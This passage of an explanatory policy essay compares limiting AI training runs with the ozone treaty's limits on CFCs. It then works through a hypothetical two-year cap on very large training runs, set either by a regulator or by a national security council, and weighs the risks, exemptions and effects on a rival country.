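Like CFCs in the 1980s, the largest AI models are made by a handful of companies. Most of these companies are in the United States or China, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. To limit the largest training runs, a government would not need to regulate millions of people, as it does to limit fossil fuel use. Some AI companies have also publicly warned that their own technology could threaten humanity, whereas CFC makers did not warn about their products until the evidence was much stronger.

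Companies could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost, whereas AI developers have no cheap substitute for a more capable general-purpose model. They could sell smaller or more specialized models, but they expect large profits from building more capable ones. Industry estimates cited in the Chatham House report put the biggest computing companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026.

CFCs were also easier to limit by quantity than computation is. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whenever a factory makes it, but programmers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If algorithms became 100 times more efficient, as Aschenbrenner forecast, a company could stay under a fixed limit and still train a model that would once have far exceeded it. A limit on computation would need regular revision, as the ozone treaty's schedule did.

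Finally, the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. A limit on AI could also protect a country from accidents by its own companies, but that benefit looks smaller to a government that expects a rival to build the same system a year later.

### An illustrative cap on training runs

In a hypothetical case, four companies in a democracy are each preparing to train a model with ten times more computation than any model so far. A rival country is about a year behind. Advocates of a two-year ban on training runs of that size can take their proposal to a regulator or to the national security council.

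| | Regulator | National security council |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Published tests suggesting that the danger grows with size, and an estimate of costs | A classified assessment that larger models would endanger the country |
| Likely opponents | AI companies, chip makers, investors, economic ministries | Armed forces and intelligence agencies that want better models, and companies in private |
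| Exemptions | Written into law, probably including some for defence | Government projects and trusted contractors |
| Openness | Public hearings, a published limit, appeals to a court | Perhaps a public limit, but mostly secret reasons |
| Durability | Slow to adopt, but a repeal needs a vote | In force within days, but a new leader can end it as quickly |

The council might not choose a cap. Its members could order better guards if they worried mostly about theft, or they might help one of the companies train its model sooner if they worried mostly about the rival. Advocates of a cap would have to convince them that the model itself was dangerous to the country, whoever owned it.

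Suppose they succeed, and each of the four training runs has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Together the runs carry a risk of about 4%. The council stops three of them within a month and moves the fourth to a military site, so a risk of 1% remains. It could be higher if people working in secret and under pressure took less care. The regulator's ban could cover all four runs and remove the whole risk, but if the legislature took two years to pass the law, the companies would finish all four runs first.

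Neither ban would bind the rival. The council could slow the rival with export controls and watch for a secret project. The regulator could more easily persuade the rival to adopt the same limit, because the regulator's evidence would be public. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example of the problem with secret evidence. A country's experts might have to show a rival how their country's computer networks work before the two could study together how AI might attack them.

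The advocates could also use both routes. The council would stop all four runs for six months, and the legislature would use that time to debate a permanent limit that the regulator would enforce. The defence ministry could still seek an exemption, but it would have to persuade the legislature rather than grant itself one. The weak point is the deadline, because companies that expected the order to lapse would have an incentive to delay the law.
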